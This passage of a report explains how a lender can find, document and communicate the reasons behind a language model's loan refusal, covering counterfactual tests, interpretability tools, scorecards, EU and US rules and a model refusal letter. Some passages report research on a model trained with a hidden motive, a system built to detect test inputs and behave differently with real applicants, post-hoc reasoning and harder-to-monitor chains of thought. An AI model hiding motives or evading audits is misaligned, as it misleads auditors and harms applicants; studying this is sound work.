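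A tool can be useful to Anthropic even if it misses things, because the company has other safeguards. The lender has less room for error when it explains a single refusal to an applicant. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) gives a rough idea of how often an investigation succeeds. The company trained a model to have a hidden motive that caused dozens of odd habits, such as adding chocolate to every recipe. An automated investigator using the text translations identified the motive in only 12 to 15% of attempts, compared with less than 3% using other tools. Finding one cause of a refusal may be easier than finding a deliberately hidden motive, but the experiment did not test that.

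Some researchers are more optimistic about understanding models from their individual neurons, the simple processing units in each layer. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that networks are much less tangled than the field assumed, so researchers may not need sparse autoencoders at all. He presents this as a working hypothesis. From early checks on the open-weight model Qwen3-32B, he estimates that about 90% of neurons have one main job, if each neuron's positive and negative responses count separately. A project he started at OpenAI in 2023 could interpret only about 1.7% of neurons. Part of the improvement comes from better tools, and the 90% figure depends on what counts as one job.

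In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found that neurons they selected in open-weight models detected harmful text better than a keyword search, but usually less well than probes (classifiers trained on labelled examples). A lender that already knows what it is looking for would therefore probably do better with a probe. Even with a reliable label for every neuron, it would still have to find out which neurons affected this refusal.

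Written reasoning may be becoming less informative, which strengthens the case for internal tools. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. If this trend continues, a lender that saves the chain of thought will have weaker evidence than it does now.

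### Whether a real explanation requires internal access

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) argues that auditors need a model's weights, activations and gradients, as well as information about how its developer built it. With internal access, auditors can attack the model more effectively and interpret its behaviour more thoroughly. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in his April 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability* that the inability to see inside models was a legal obstacle to using them for some purposes, such as mortgage assessments, where the law requires explanations.

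Amodei's example overstates what the law requires. US lenders must give the principal reasons for a decision but need not explain how each factor counted, and the Court of Justice did not accept a complex formula as an explanation. A circuit diagram in the letter would be even worse. It might connect a feature for missed payments to the word "refuse" through forty other features without telling the applicant whether to dispute the landlord's note. If an official has to justify a decision under a legal rule, the diagram would not do that either.

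*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defends tests that use only inputs and outputs. It treats them as the minimum for an audit and points out that their results are guaranteed to match how the system behaves in practice. An interpretation of activations has no such guarantee. However, the guarantee covers only the cases tested. A system built to recognise artificial inputs, like the one by Slack and colleagues, can behave differently with real applicants.

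The two sides are partly answering different questions. The applicant is asking about outputs, so internal access may suggest an answer sooner, but a counterfactual test has to confirm it. An auditor may have to decide whether a system that passes every test would also behave well in untested situations. Casper and colleagues have the stronger argument there, because two systems can give identical outputs in every test and still behave differently in those situations. Their argument is strongest when the organisation under audit has a motive to hide something.

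### When an open-weight model is worth the cost

Access to the model's internals would help the lender most by letting it test influences that it can't remove from a file. Suppose the lender worries that the model inferred the applicant's ethnicity from the shops, names and money transfers in her bank statements. Deleting every clue would leave very little of the statements. With an open-weight model, the lender could find a direction for ethnicity in the activations, move the activations to the midpoint along that direction, as Karvonen and Marks did, and run the file another 200 times. If the model still refused in about 184 runs, whatever that direction captures had little effect. If refusals fell to 120, the lender would have reason to suspect discrimination.

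The lender would need a control before drawing that conclusion, because any edit might disturb the model. It could compare its edit with a change in a random direction, as Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did for one of theirs. If a random edit of the same size also reduced refusals to 120, the reduction would not be evidence that ethnicity affected the decisions. A null result would not rule out an effect of ethnicity, since the model might represent ethnicity in a way that a single direction does not capture.

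The lender would not have to build all the tools itself. Anthropic has released natural language autoencoders for several open-weight models. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improved Jacobian lens, with public code and a demonstration on Qwen3.6-27B, though they ask readers to treat the work as preliminary. These tools work only with particular models, so the lender should check which ones they cover before choosing a model. Besides paying to run the model, it would need engineers who can interpret the results. The lender couldn't use these tools on a hosted Claude model, although Anthropic can.

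An open-weight model also has advantages that require no interpretability research. The main one is being able to keep the exact version that assessed the applicant and test it months later. For most complaints, this would help more than seeing the activations, and it is probably the better reason to switch.

Switching to an open-weight model for better access to its internals makes most sense for a large lender whose officers usually follow the model and whose files contain many indirect clues to ethnicity or religion. Such a lender can spread the cost over many decisions, and an undetected bias would affect many people. A small lender whose officers study each file and decide for themselves would gain much less, because the reasons it has to give are the officers' own. Any lender considering the change should first test both models on past applications with known outcomes. If the open-weight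 model misreads more payslips or turns down more people who would have repaid, better access to its internals is unlikely to make up for the extra mistakes.

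## Designing and documenting a decision so that it can be explained

If a model recommends a refusal, the lender has to estimate the reasons afterwards, using counterfactual tests or internal tools. The lender can avoid much of this work by giving the model a narrower task, such as counting late rent payments, and using a fixed points table to make the decision. Anyone can then work out the reasons by hand.

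### Four ways to divide the work

The lender could let the model decide. It could have the model score each application against a written rubric and approve those above a pass mark. It could use the model only to extract facts, such as monthly income, and enter them in a fixed scorecard. Or a loan officer could decide after reading the model's summary of the file.

| Who does what | What the lender can explain exactly | What still depends on the model | Main cost |
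|---|---|---|---|
| The model decides | What went in, what came out and which version ran | Every reason for the result | Little labour per decision, but hundreds of test runs for each one the lender has to explain |
| The model scores against a rubric | How the scores led to the result | Why each score was high or low | Writing and testing the rubric; the model can't use anything the rubric leaves out |
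| The model extracts facts for a scorecard | How each fact affected the result, and what would have changed it | Whether the facts are right | Building the scorecard and checking the facts; less accuracy on unusual files |
| An officer decides with a summary | The officer's reasons, if she records them when she decides | What she noticed and what she never saw | The officer's time; less consistency between officers |

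When the model decides, an improper influence can continue for years because nothing in the process prompts anyone to look for it. The lender can at least reduce the role of chance by running the model several times and taking the majority decision. If the model would refuse an application in 70% of runs, a majority vote over 21 runs would refuse it about 97% of the time, although the vote would not show the reason for the refusal.

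A rubric might allow up to five points each for affordability, payment history and stability of income. Each score is still the model's judgement, even though the result looks like a scorecard. Late rent could lower the score for stability of income as well as the one for payment history, and the lender would then wrongly tell the applicant that her income was unstable. Arcuschin and colleagues found signs that models sometimes reach an answer first and then generate reasons for it, and a model could likewise pick scores to fit a decision it has already reached. The lender can make both problems less likely by scoring each criterion in a separate request that includes only the relevant documents. It can also run a counterfactual test on each score. If removing the late payments changes the income score, the model isn't scoring the criteria separately.

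A loan officer who works from a model's summary of an application can give honest reasons for her decision, but only based on what she saw. If the summary left out the landlord's explanation for late rent, she could not take it into account. The lender can link each line of the summary to its source passage, and have the officer open the originals and write down her view before she sees any recommendation. At 20 minutes a file, reviewing 10,000 applications a year this way would take about 3,300 hours, or roughly two full-time officers. Even then, people don't reliably catch a model's mistakes.

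### A scorecard for the refused loan

Suppose the lender had used the model only to extract facts, and its scorecard had a pass mark of 65. The applicant's repayments would take 22% of her take-home pay (eight months' pay spread over 36 months, ignoring interest).

| Item | Points available | Her file | Her points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repayments as a share of take-home pay | Under 15%: 30; 15% to under 20%: 25; 20% to under 25%: 20; 25% or more: 0 | 22% | 20 |
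| Late rent payments in the past year | None: 30; one: 15; two: 5; more: 0 | Two | 5 |
| All other items | Up to 40 | | 35 |
| Total | 100 | | 60 |

She is five points short of passing. With one late payment instead of two, she would have scored 70. If she had asked for seven months' pay instead of eight, the repayments would have taken 19.4% of her pay, and she would have passed with exactly 65. The lender can tell her this without any test runs. It also has points to compare again, as the method in the commentary to Regulation B requires. It can show a European court the principles it "actually applied". Her postcode had no direct effect because it isn't on the scorecard, although another item could act as a substitute for it.

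The weak point is the extraction. Suppose another applicant has the same points on the other items but paid late only once. The landlord's note and the bank statements both mention that payment, and the model counts it twice. The applicant gets 60 points instead of 70. The lender refuses a loan that it should have granted under its own policy, and sends a clear, specific letter citing a late payment that never happened. A counterfactual test would not expose the mistake, because the extracted number of late payments did decide the result. To find the mistake, someone has to compare that number with the documents.

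If the model extracts ten facts from each file and gets each one right 99% of the time, with independent errors, almost one file in ten will contain an extraction error. Most of these errors won't change the decision, so checks should concentrate on applicants near the pass mark. The lender could save the source passage with every fact and have a second model repeat the extraction, with an officer resolving disagreements. It could also show the applicant the extracted facts before deciding, since she is the person most likely to spot a late payment that isn't hers.

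Extraction is much easier to test than a recommendation because it has right answers. The lender can label a few hundred files by hand, measure the error rate, and repeat the test whenever the model changes. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues cite Singapore's financial regulator as saying that right answers can be hard to find for newer uses of generative AI, and they are often hard to find when deciding whether to refuse a loan.

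A scorecard also ignores whatever its designers left out. If the landlord explained that the applicant paid late because she was in hospital, the model would extract only "two" and lose the explanation. The lender could let an officer override the score, but it would then have to record and explain the officer's reasons too. This design still seems the best of the four for ordinary consumer loans, because most of the relevant facts fit into a table. It would suit a disability claim badly if the outcome depended on which of two medical reports to believe, and an official should decide such a claim herself.

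Using a scorecard does not exempt a lender from Article 22 of the GDPR. A decision based solely on a points table is as automated as one based solely on a language model's output, but it is easier to explain.

### Rudin's case for interpretable models

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, made the best-known argument for readable rules in her 2019 article *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead*. She calls a model interpretable if a person can follow its workings directly, as with a short list of rules or a points table. She argues that an explanation made afterwards can't be completely faithful to a black box, because an explanation that matched the model in every case could replace it. An explanation that matches in only 90% of cases may be wrong about any particular applicant.

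Rudin also denies that black boxes are generally more accurate when the data consist of meaningful variables, such as age or number of previous offences. She gives the example of COMPAS, a commercial system that US courts have used to predict reoffending and that may draw on more than 130 factors. A few rules based mainly on age and criminal record were about as accurate. She argues that this happens because many different models often fit such data almost equally well, and at least one of them is likely to be simple. She proposes that nobody should use a black box for certain high-stakes decisions if an interpretable model performs as well. A milder version of her proposal would require anyone introducing a black box to report how accurate the interpretable options were.

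The philosopher Alex John London argued that accuracy can matter more than explanation. Doctors often use treatments that work for reasons nobody fully understands, and patients are better off for it. The argument is strong for a diagnosis but weaker for a loan, because the law entitles a refused applicant to reasons and she cannot contest an average accuracy rate.

People also don't always use a readable model well. Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues reported in 2021 that participants who could see how a simple model priced flats were worse at noticing its large mistakes, apparently because they had too much information to take in. This is a reason to show an officer only the few items that mattered, but it doesn't support using a model that nobody can read.

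The most serious limitation for a lender is that much of Rudin's evidence comes from tables, and a short list of rules can't process free text such as a landlord's note. A lender can use a language model to fill in a scorecard from the note, but this loses any information that doesn't fit the scorecard's columns.

Recent evidence on tabular data mostly supports her. In 2025 Sven Kruschel and colleagues tested seven additive models, which add up a separate, readable contribution from each factor, against seven common alternatives on 20 datasets. They found no strict trade-off between accuracy and interpretability. A 2025 paper on credit default by Alonso-Robisco and colleagues, cited by Pérez-Cruz and colleagues, proposes constraining a model's logic during training to improve both its predictions and its interpretability. Neither paper establishes how a scorecard would compare with a current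 language model that reads the whole file.

A lender can measure how much accuracy it would lose by using an explainable scorecard instead of a language model. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues suggest that developers should have to justify choosing a complex model by showing how much better it performs than simpler "challenger" models in varied scenarios. If 50 in every 1,000 borrowers defaulted under the language model and 53 under the scorecard, choosing the explainable model would mean three more defaults per thousand loans. But a comparison on past loans is incomplete, because the lender doesn't know whether the people it refused would have repaid.

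### Records to keep for each decision

*The right to explanation in the AI Act*, a non-binding manual written for Austria's social affairs ministry by the Research Institute – Digital Human Rights Center (2025), recommends that companies be able to state which data and criteria mattered and how much, what the AI system contributed, and whether a person could correct the result and whether they did. It also recommends naming the person or department responsible. A company can give these answers only if it has kept the evidence for them.

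| Record | Why the lender needs it |
|---|---|
| The exact input, including the instructions and the order of the documents | To run the same case again |
| The model's snapshot name, settings, date and time | To judge whether a later test used the same version |
| The full output, with any chain of thought and token probabilities | To show what the officer had in front of her |
| Each extracted fact or score, with the passage behind it | To let the applicant dispute a specific fact |
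| The scorecard, rubric or lending policy in force that day | To apply the right rules in a review |
| What the officer opened, changed and wrote, with times | To show whether she made the decision and why |
| Repeated runs and counterfactual tests from soon after a refusal | To have evidence if the provider withdraws the model |
| The letter, and the name of the person who approved it | To check the stated reasons against the other records |

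The officer should record the reasons for her decision before anyone complains. Courts may distrust reasons given only after a complaint, as Westminster council found in its homelessness case.

How long to keep these records depends on who might ask for them. Under Article 26 of the AI Act, deployers will have to keep a high-risk system's automatic logs for at least six months. Regulation B requires US lenders to keep applications and related records for 25 months after they notify the applicant. But the applicant has five years to sue under ECOA, so a lender that deletes its test results after 25 months could lose its best evidence. Under the GDPR, however, a controller may not keep personal data longer than it needs them. A lender in Europe should therefore choose a period that matches the time people have to bring claims, and write down why.

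### What a provider must supply under the AI Act

Renting a model limits what a firm can know about it. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues cite a 2024 survey by the UK's financial regulators in which half of the respondents only partly understood the AI they used, because it came from third parties. The AI Act addresses this with duties to share information, but these duties start at different times and don't always benefit the deployer.

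Article 13 will be the most useful. It requires the provider of a high-risk system to give deployers instructions that cover the system's purpose, accuracy and known risks. Where applicable, the instructions must also describe any features that help explain the system's outputs, and how to interpret those outputs. Article 26 then requires the deployer to follow the instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor it, and tell people when it helps make decisions about them. For credit scoring and the other uses in Annex III, both articles apply from 2 December 2027. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* attributes that date to the new Article 113. According to the Austrian manual, Article 86 carries no direct fine, but a company that fails to tell people about the system can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

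Article 53 requires providers of general-purpose models, which include most large language models, to give documentation to companies that build the models into their own AI systems. This documentation covers matters such as acceptable uses, input formats, size limits and the type and origin of the training data, but it would not explain why the model recommended refusing a loan. Providers of free and open-source models are exempt from this duty unless the model poses systemic risks. Article 53 has applied since 2 August 2025, and the EU's AI Office has had powers to enforce it since 2 August 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*. Providers of models already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

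The information the lender can ask for also depends on what it bought. If it bought a complete screening product, the supplier receives the Article 53 documentation and will have to give the lender instructions under Article 13. If the lender wrote its own prompts for a hosted model, it can probably ask for the Article 53 documentation itself. But it may then count as the provider of the screening system, in which case it would have to write the instructions itself.

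Technical standards do not yet fill these gaps. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, lists only one published harmonised standard for high-risk systems, on quality management. General-purpose models have a code of practice, but following it doesn't create a legal presumption that a provider complies with the Act.

### What to ask for in the contract

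A lender that uses a hosted model should try to get the following in its contract:

- a dated snapshot that stays available for a stated period, ideally as long as applicants can bring claims
- notice before the provider changes the snapshot, its safety filters, its hidden instructions or the software that runs it
- permission to run repeated tests, including tests on old files
- token probabilities, and the chain of thought if the model writes one
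- help with questions from a regulator or court, including confidential disclosure of trade secrets
- documentation detailed enough for the notices that the lender has to send
- limits on how long the provider keeps applicants' data

The documentation clause matters in Colorado, where the law's duties on developers may not reach the provider of a general-purpose model.

Small lenders will rarely have the bargaining power to get all of this, and they shouldn't count on insurance to cover the remaining risk. The American Banker opinion piece *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* cites a finding that US lawsuits related to generative AI grew by 978% between 2021 and 2025, and warns that standard insurance policies leave significant gaps. A lender that can't get a fixed version would do better to use the model only for extraction, where it can measure the effect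 of every change, or to run an open-weight model.

### What US bank supervisors expect

The main US guidance on model risk no longer covers language models. On 17 April 2026 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, joined the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation in replacing guidance from 2011. OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) excludes generative and agentic AI because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". It also excludes rule-based software with no statistical, economic or financial theory behind it. If a language model extracted facts for a points table that staff had written by hand without such a theory, the guidance would cover neither the model nor the table, though it would cover a scorecard that analysts had fitted to past repayments. The guidance is aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets,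 and supervisors will not criticize a bank for ignoring it.

The OCC partly filled the gap on 4 November with a framework for its examiners, *Super Intelligence* (OCC, 2026), whose title uses the US government's new term for AI. The framework covers credit decisions and suggests that banks classify each use of AI by the consequences of failure, how much agency the AI is given and the degree of human oversight, rather than by how sophisticated the technology is. The same language model would therefore be riskier when it decides on loans than when it summarises files. For riskier uses, the framework suggests tighter limits on autonomy, more human oversight and independent validation, and better plans for failure.

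The OCC's AI framework for banks treats explainability as only one of its risk factors and sets no enforceable standards, according to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026). Better Markets, a group that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, complains that the framework ignores fair-lending risks when algorithms deny credit without clear reasons, as reported in NJTODAY.NEWS's *Watchdog says OCC's AI guidance for banks fails to protect loan applicants* (2026). The framework leaves banks' existing legal duties unchanged, so a bank could satisfy an examiner with monitoring and human checks and still break ECOA by giving an applicant the wrong reason for a denial.

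Examiners may still ask for evidence. PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026) reported in June that regulators had begun to raise AI in routine examinations. According to Pape's *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (2026), state agencies, which supervise about 79% of US banks, now have a set of questions, documents and risk tiers from their umbrella group.

### What can stand in for an explanation

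Pérez-Cruz and colleagues consider most directly what a supervisor might accept when a model can't be fully explained. In a paper for the Financial Stability Institute, part of the Bank for International Settlements, they propose waivers for complex models that clearly and significantly outperform simpler ones. The gap in explainability would have to be limited, and the firm would need the safeguards they recommend, such as repeat testing and human oversight. If a failure could seriously harm customers or the firm, the firm would also have to be ready to stop using the model quickly. The paper presents their own views and is not binding. They also warn that poor explainability may confine language models to low-risk activities, which would rule out using them to decide on loans.

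The same paper describes how supervisors elsewhere have taken different positions on third-party models. Japan's financial regulator accepts that a firm may have to validate a supplier's model using the best information available. The central bank of the United Arab Emirates considers a third-party model unfit for purpose if the firm doesn't fully understand it. No hosted language model could currently pass that test. The International Association of Insurance Supervisors suggests that insurers could use complex AI only to challenge and refine traditional models. It also suggests that a system without enough confidence in unexpected conditions should fail safely or pass the case to a person.

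The US National Institute of Standards and Technology published four voluntary principles of explainable AI in 2021. A system should give evidence or reasons for its outputs, and these explanations should be understandable to its users and correctly reflect how it produced the output. The fourth principle, knowledge limits, comes closest to a substitute for explanation, because it requires a system to operate only under the conditions it was designed for and when it is sufficiently confident. A lender could apply it by sending a file to an officer whenever repeated runs disagree or a document is of an unfamiliar type. But a model can give the same answer every time for a bad reason, so agreement between runs does not prove that the memo is accurate.

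ISO/IEC 42001, a 2023 international standard on how organisations manage AI, calls for risk and impact assessments, documentation, event logs and controls on suppliers. It is voluntary unless a contract or law requires it, and an outside auditor can certify that an organisation meets it. A certificate would be some evidence that the lender keeps the records it needs, but not that any particular explanation is accurate, so a certified lender could still send the applicant a letter that leaves out her late rent.

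## Writing the explanation and answering a challenge

The applicant asked why the lender refused her loan. The counterfactual tests point to two late rent payments, and the lender must now tell her this in a letter she can check and act on.

### What belongs in the letter

The business manual by the Research Institute – Digital Human Rights Center includes a model reply to a request under Article 86 of the AI Act. The reply first describes the system's role and rates the system's influence on the decision as high, medium or low. It then covers the input data, the "processing logic", the output, the weight of each criterion and the effects on the person. The manual recommends adding how to complain to the authority that supervises AI systems. The AI Act sets no deadline for replying, so the manual uses the GDPR's one-month deadline. If Article 86 doesn't apply, the company should still reply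 and explain why it doesn't apply.

The template is a good checklist, but a letter that follows its order makes the applicant read about the system before she reaches the reasons. The template also has no place to say what would have changed the result. A lender that has to fill in "processing logic" for a language model will be tempted to write something empty, such as "the system analysed your data using advanced AI".

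The other main guide is *Explaining decisions made with AI*, by the UK's data protection regulator (the ICO) and its national institute for data science (The Alan Turing Institute). Its chapter *What goes into an explanation?* lists six types of explanation: rationale, responsibility, data, fairness, safety and performance, and impact. A refused applicant mostly needs the first three, which cover the reasons in everyday language, who to contact for a human review, and which data the organisation used.

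This guidance dates from 2020 and has never been a statutory code. After the Data (Use and Access) Act passed in June 2025, a notice said the guidance was under review. The notice on the ICO's *Part 1 The basics of explaining AI* now says only that the Act's data protection provisions are in force, and *Technology*, an ICO list of guidance in preparation, does not include a revision.

ICO's *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026), a draft on automated decision-making from 31 March, better indicates the regulator's current view. It was still a draft on 13 November, when ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026) described the guidance as "forthcoming". Under the draft, people must get information about their own outcome, and repeating the privacy notice is not enough. A loan applicant might need to know what data the lender processed, what period it covered, what the system decided and which risk factors the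 system identified. According to Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision making guidance*, the ICO also warns against "overly-technical or complex explanations" of algorithms.

### A letter for the refused loan

This letter is for a lender in the EU whose loan officer adopted the model's recommendation. The names, dates and amounts are invented, and the test results come from the earlier example.

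> Dear Ms Hofer,
>
> On 3 November we refused your application for a loan of €16,000 over three years. The main reason was that you paid your rent late twice in the past year. Your rent was due on 1 March and 1 June, and your bank statements show that you paid it on 9 March and 12 June. Your landlord's note also mentions both payments.
>
> Your income also counted against you, but less. Even when we raised it by 50%, our system still recommended refusal in most of our tests.
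>
> The system is a language model, a computer program that reads and writes text. It read your application form, your landlord's note and your bank statements from November 2025 to October 2026, and recommended refusal. A loan officer accepted the recommendation without assessing your documents herself.
>
> The system does not always give the same answer. After the decision we ran your application through it 200 times, and it recommended refusal 184 times. When we changed the file to show both rent payments on time, it recommended refusal 36 times out of 200.
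>
> If a date is wrong, or if you had a reason for paying late that we should know about, please tell us. You can also ask for a new decision by a person who was not involved in this one, even if you have nothing to add. That person will read all your documents and can approve the loan. Please write to our loan review team at the address above. We will reply within a month, free of charge.
>
> You can ask us for a copy of everything the system read and wrote about you. You can also complain to the data protection authority or go to court.

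The dates let her compare the lender's information with her own records, which she could not do with a phrase like "payment history".

It would be false to write that the loan officer had carefully reviewed the application, and the lender's log of which documents she opened could be used to prove it. Many lenders would still want to soften the sentence about her, because it is an admission that the decision was probably solely automated.

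In the letter, the lender gives test counts and does not promise that the applicant would have got the loan if she had paid on time. The letter also doesn't mention her postcode. If she asks about it, the lender should tell her that the tests could not rule out a small effect, so it can't truthfully say that her postcode played no part.

She will probably also want to know how long the late payments will count against her. The lender could find out by testing a version of her file in which they happened much earlier. Until it does, it should not suggest that a year of punctual rent would be enough.

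A US lender would give the same main reason but would have to add the wording that federal law requires, including a statement of her right to ask about information from the landlord.

### The letter the memo would have produced

A lender that trusted the model's memo might have sent the following letter instead.

| Sentence in the bad letter | What is wrong with it |
|---|---|
| "After careful consideration, we are unable to offer you a loan." | Nobody considered the file carefully. The sentence conceals both the model's part and the officer's. |
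| "We took your full financial circumstances into account." | She can't tell which documents the model read, so she doesn't learn that her landlord's note was one of them. |
| "Your income is too low for the loan you requested." | This comes straight from the memo. Income had some influence, but the main reason is missing. |
| "You are welcome to reapply if your income rises." | With half as much income again, the model still recommended refusal in 64% of runs. She could find a better job and get the same answer. |
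| "Our system is proprietary, so we cannot give further details." | She can learn about her late rent without learning any trade secret. In the EU, an authority or court decides what a company may withhold on this ground. |
| "This decision is final." | She has a right to contest it and to have a person look at it. |

These sentences would all look normal in a refusal letter, and a compliance officer who had seen only the memo might well approve them.

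### Regulators, auditors and courts

The ICO distinguishes outcome-based explanations, which concern a particular decision, from process-based ones, which concern how an organisation designed and ran its system. The applicant's letter is almost entirely about the outcome, but other readers need more about the process.

A data protection authority that investigates her complaint will want to see the memo, the instructions and the tests, and will probably ask how many other people received a wrong reason. The lender should be able to answer with its mention rate, the number of refusals it has tested and the number of letters it has corrected. The lender can also give the authority confidential material that it left out of the letter.

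An auditor must be able to repeat the tests, so the lender must provide its full records, including results for edits that had no effect. The 36 refusals out of 200 amount to a refusal rate of 18%, with a margin of error of about five percentage points.

A court will focus on what happened on 3 November. The officer may have to testify about which documents she opened. The lender's expert should claim only what the tests established, which is an 80 to 89% chance that the late payments made the difference.

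These accounts can differ in length and vocabulary, but they must all give the same main reason, because her lawyer will compare them if the case goes to court.

### Whether explanations help people spot mistakes

*Credit where credit is due* (Belton, Bogiatzis-Gibbons and colleagues, 2025), a research note published by the UK's Financial Conduct Authority, reports the largest relevant experiment. In it, 8,860 UK adults saw five invented loan applications and were paid for judging correctly whether each decision was right. A simple decision tree had made the decisions, three of which were wrongful refusals. In one, the algorithm used a false record of a debt collection. In another, it used only debt collections and ignored an income of £180,000. In the third, it ignored relevant facts, including an income of £280,000.

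Each participant saw one of four kinds of explanation. The first listed all the data available to the algorithm, with their sources and the averages for past applicants, but did not show how the algorithm used them. The second listed only the facts the algorithm had considered and how much each mattered. The third added sources and averages to the second, and the fourth also included the exact decision rule.

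| Explanation | Noticed the false record | Noticed the reliance on one fact | Noticed the ignored facts | Felt confident about challenging errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All available data | 92% | 77% | 51% | 72% |
| Facts considered, with their importance | 94% | 71% | 40% | 78% |
| The same, with sources and averages | 95% | 71% | 36% | 76% |
| The same, with the decision rule | 93% | 59% | 31% | 76% |

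The participants who saw the rule were the worst at noticing that it had produced an unreasonable result. Belton and colleagues suggest that these participants checked whether the algorithm had followed its rule, not whether the rule made sense. In the first group, 94% accepted the correct refusal, about the same as in the other groups, so its members were not just more suspicious of everything. Yet they were the least confident, and only 62% thought the information was sufficient, compared with 74 to 78% in the other groups.

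Every group in the study received some explanation, so the results cannot show whether any of the explanations was better than none. The researchers counted a decision as wrong if it differed from their own prediction of missed payments, which real lenders might dispute. A real applicant also knows her own finances far better than the participants knew an invented person's.

The results support a loan letter that lists all the data given to the model as well as the facts that mattered most. But no participant in the experiment saw all the data together with the importance of each fact, so that combination is untested. A lender could test it by planting a mistake in two versions of the letter and comparing how many readers dispute the mistake. To detect a rise from 60% to 70% in the share who dispute it, the lender would need about 350 readers per version. Asking readers whether they found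 the letter helpful would be easier, but more than 90% of every group in this experiment said yes.

Experiments with language models have also found that explanations can increase trust without improving judgement. In a 2025 study of 308 people, Sunnie Kim and colleagues found that explanations made participants rely more on a model's answers, right or wrong. Participants relied less on wrong answers when the model also gave sources, or when its explanation was inconsistent. Mark Steyvers and colleagues reported the same year that longer explanations made people more confident in a model's answers even when the extra length did not make the answers more accurate. These findings may matter more for the loan officer than for the applicant, because the officer reads a fluent memo with every file.

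### What the reviewer needs, and how often reviewers defer

Under the ICO draft, if the applicant asks for a review, the reviewer should have all the relevant data and original facts, consider any new evidence, and have the authority to change the decision. The lender should record how the reviewer conducted the review and reply within a month, or within three if the request is complex. Routine spot checks do not count as such a review, because the applicant has not asked for them.

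The reviewer, like an officer deciding a new application, should write down her own view of the documents before she sees the memo. She then needs the memo, the test results and the letter, because she must judge whether the lender gave the right reason as well as whether it made the right decision.

People can defer heavily to a model. Kyra Wilson and colleagues (2025) had 528 people screen job candidates with recommendations from a simulated AI system. Without the system, or with an unbiased version, participants chose candidates of different races at equal rates. When its recommendations favored one race, they chose the favored candidates up to 90% of the time. Ben Green and Yiling Chen (2019) found in experiments on lending and bail that participants could not judge an algorithm's accuracy and did not rely on it less when it performed badly.

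The participants in Green and Chen's experiments were members of the public, and experienced staff may do better. Maria De-Arteaga and colleagues (2020) studied workers who screened calls about child neglect and abuse in a US county, where a technical fault had caused some risk scores to be wrong. The workers were less likely to follow the wrong scores than the correct ones, even though overruling a score could require a supervisor's approval. They also had information about the families that the score did not reflect. A loan officer who reads only the memo would not have this kind of additional information. In the UK, the ICO's *ADM impact assessment* (2026) reports evidence that organisations are inconsistent about meaningful human involvement.

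These studies vary too much to predict how a particular lender's staff will behave. A low overrule rate doesn't show whether officers are deferring to the model or the model is good. A lender can test for deference by adding invented files with wrong recommendations to the officers' work. If the officers catch 14 out of 40, the detection rate is 35%, with a margin of error of about 15 points, and the lender should not describe their agreement with the model as independent review.

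The Research Institute – Digital Human Rights Center recommends training staff about over-reliance and building systems that show their uncertainty. The loan officer's screen could show that the model recommended refusal in 12 of 20 runs, which should prompt more scrutiny than a single confidently worded memo.

Review results are also evidence about the model. As the ICO draft points out, a system may have a problem if reviewers regularly change its decisions. A review team that never changes a decision deserves the same scrutiny.

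### Correcting a wrong reason

Suppose the lender sent the bad letter and ran its tests only after the applicant complained. It now knows that it gave her the wrong main reason. It should tell her so directly:

> On 3 November we told you that we refused your loan because your income was too low. That was not the main reason, and we are sorry. The main reason was two late rent payments, on 9 March and 12 June.

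The rest of the correction should match the good letter, and any time limit for asking for a review should restart. The lender should also ask whether she acted on the first letter, for example by taking extra work to raise her income. The lender may still think the refusal was justified, but she has not yet had a chance to answer the real reason for it.

In the United States, Regulation B requires a lender that discovers an error in an adverse action notice to correct it as soon as possible. The lender can avoid liability if the error was mechanical, electronic or clerical, was unintentional, and occurred despite reasonable procedures to prevent such errors. A lender that routinely copied memos into letters without checking them would struggle to meet those conditions.

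The reviewer may refuse the loan again for a different reason, such as a debt the model did not account for. That is a new decision, and it needs its own date, reasons and right of review. The lender still has to correct the first letter and must not present the debt as the reason for the November refusal.

If the applicant shows that a fact was wrong, perhaps because the landlord confused her with another tenant, the lender should correct its records and have the reviewer decide from the corrected file. Running the model again and reporting that it still recommends refusal would not be enough, because she asked for a person to decide.

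The lender then has to look for other people with the same problem. In the earlier example, the memos left out late rent in 39 of the 60 applications where it had changed the recommendation. If the lender had copied its letters from the memos, those 39 people would need corrections too, whether or not they had complained.

### When there is no truthful explanation to give

Testing may not produce a reason, either because the provider retired the model before the lender could test it or because the results are too weak. Suppose the model recommends refusing an unchanged file in 55% of runs, and no realistic edit moves that figure by more than a few points. The lender could truthfully tell the applicant that the recommendation was close to chance, but that would not justify refusing the loan. The lender should withdraw the refusal and have an officer who has not seen the memo decide from the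 documents. The new letter can give that officer's reasons.

This works only if the officer is free to approve the loan. If her manager asks her to find grounds for the existing refusal, her reasons will be no more faithful than those in the memo.

In other cases the tests produce a clear reason that the lender cannot defend. If removing the clues to an applicant's ethnicity cut refusals from 92% of runs to 40%, a truthful letter would amount to an admission of discrimination, however it was worded. The lender should withdraw the refusal and stop using the model's recommendations while it finds out who else was affected.

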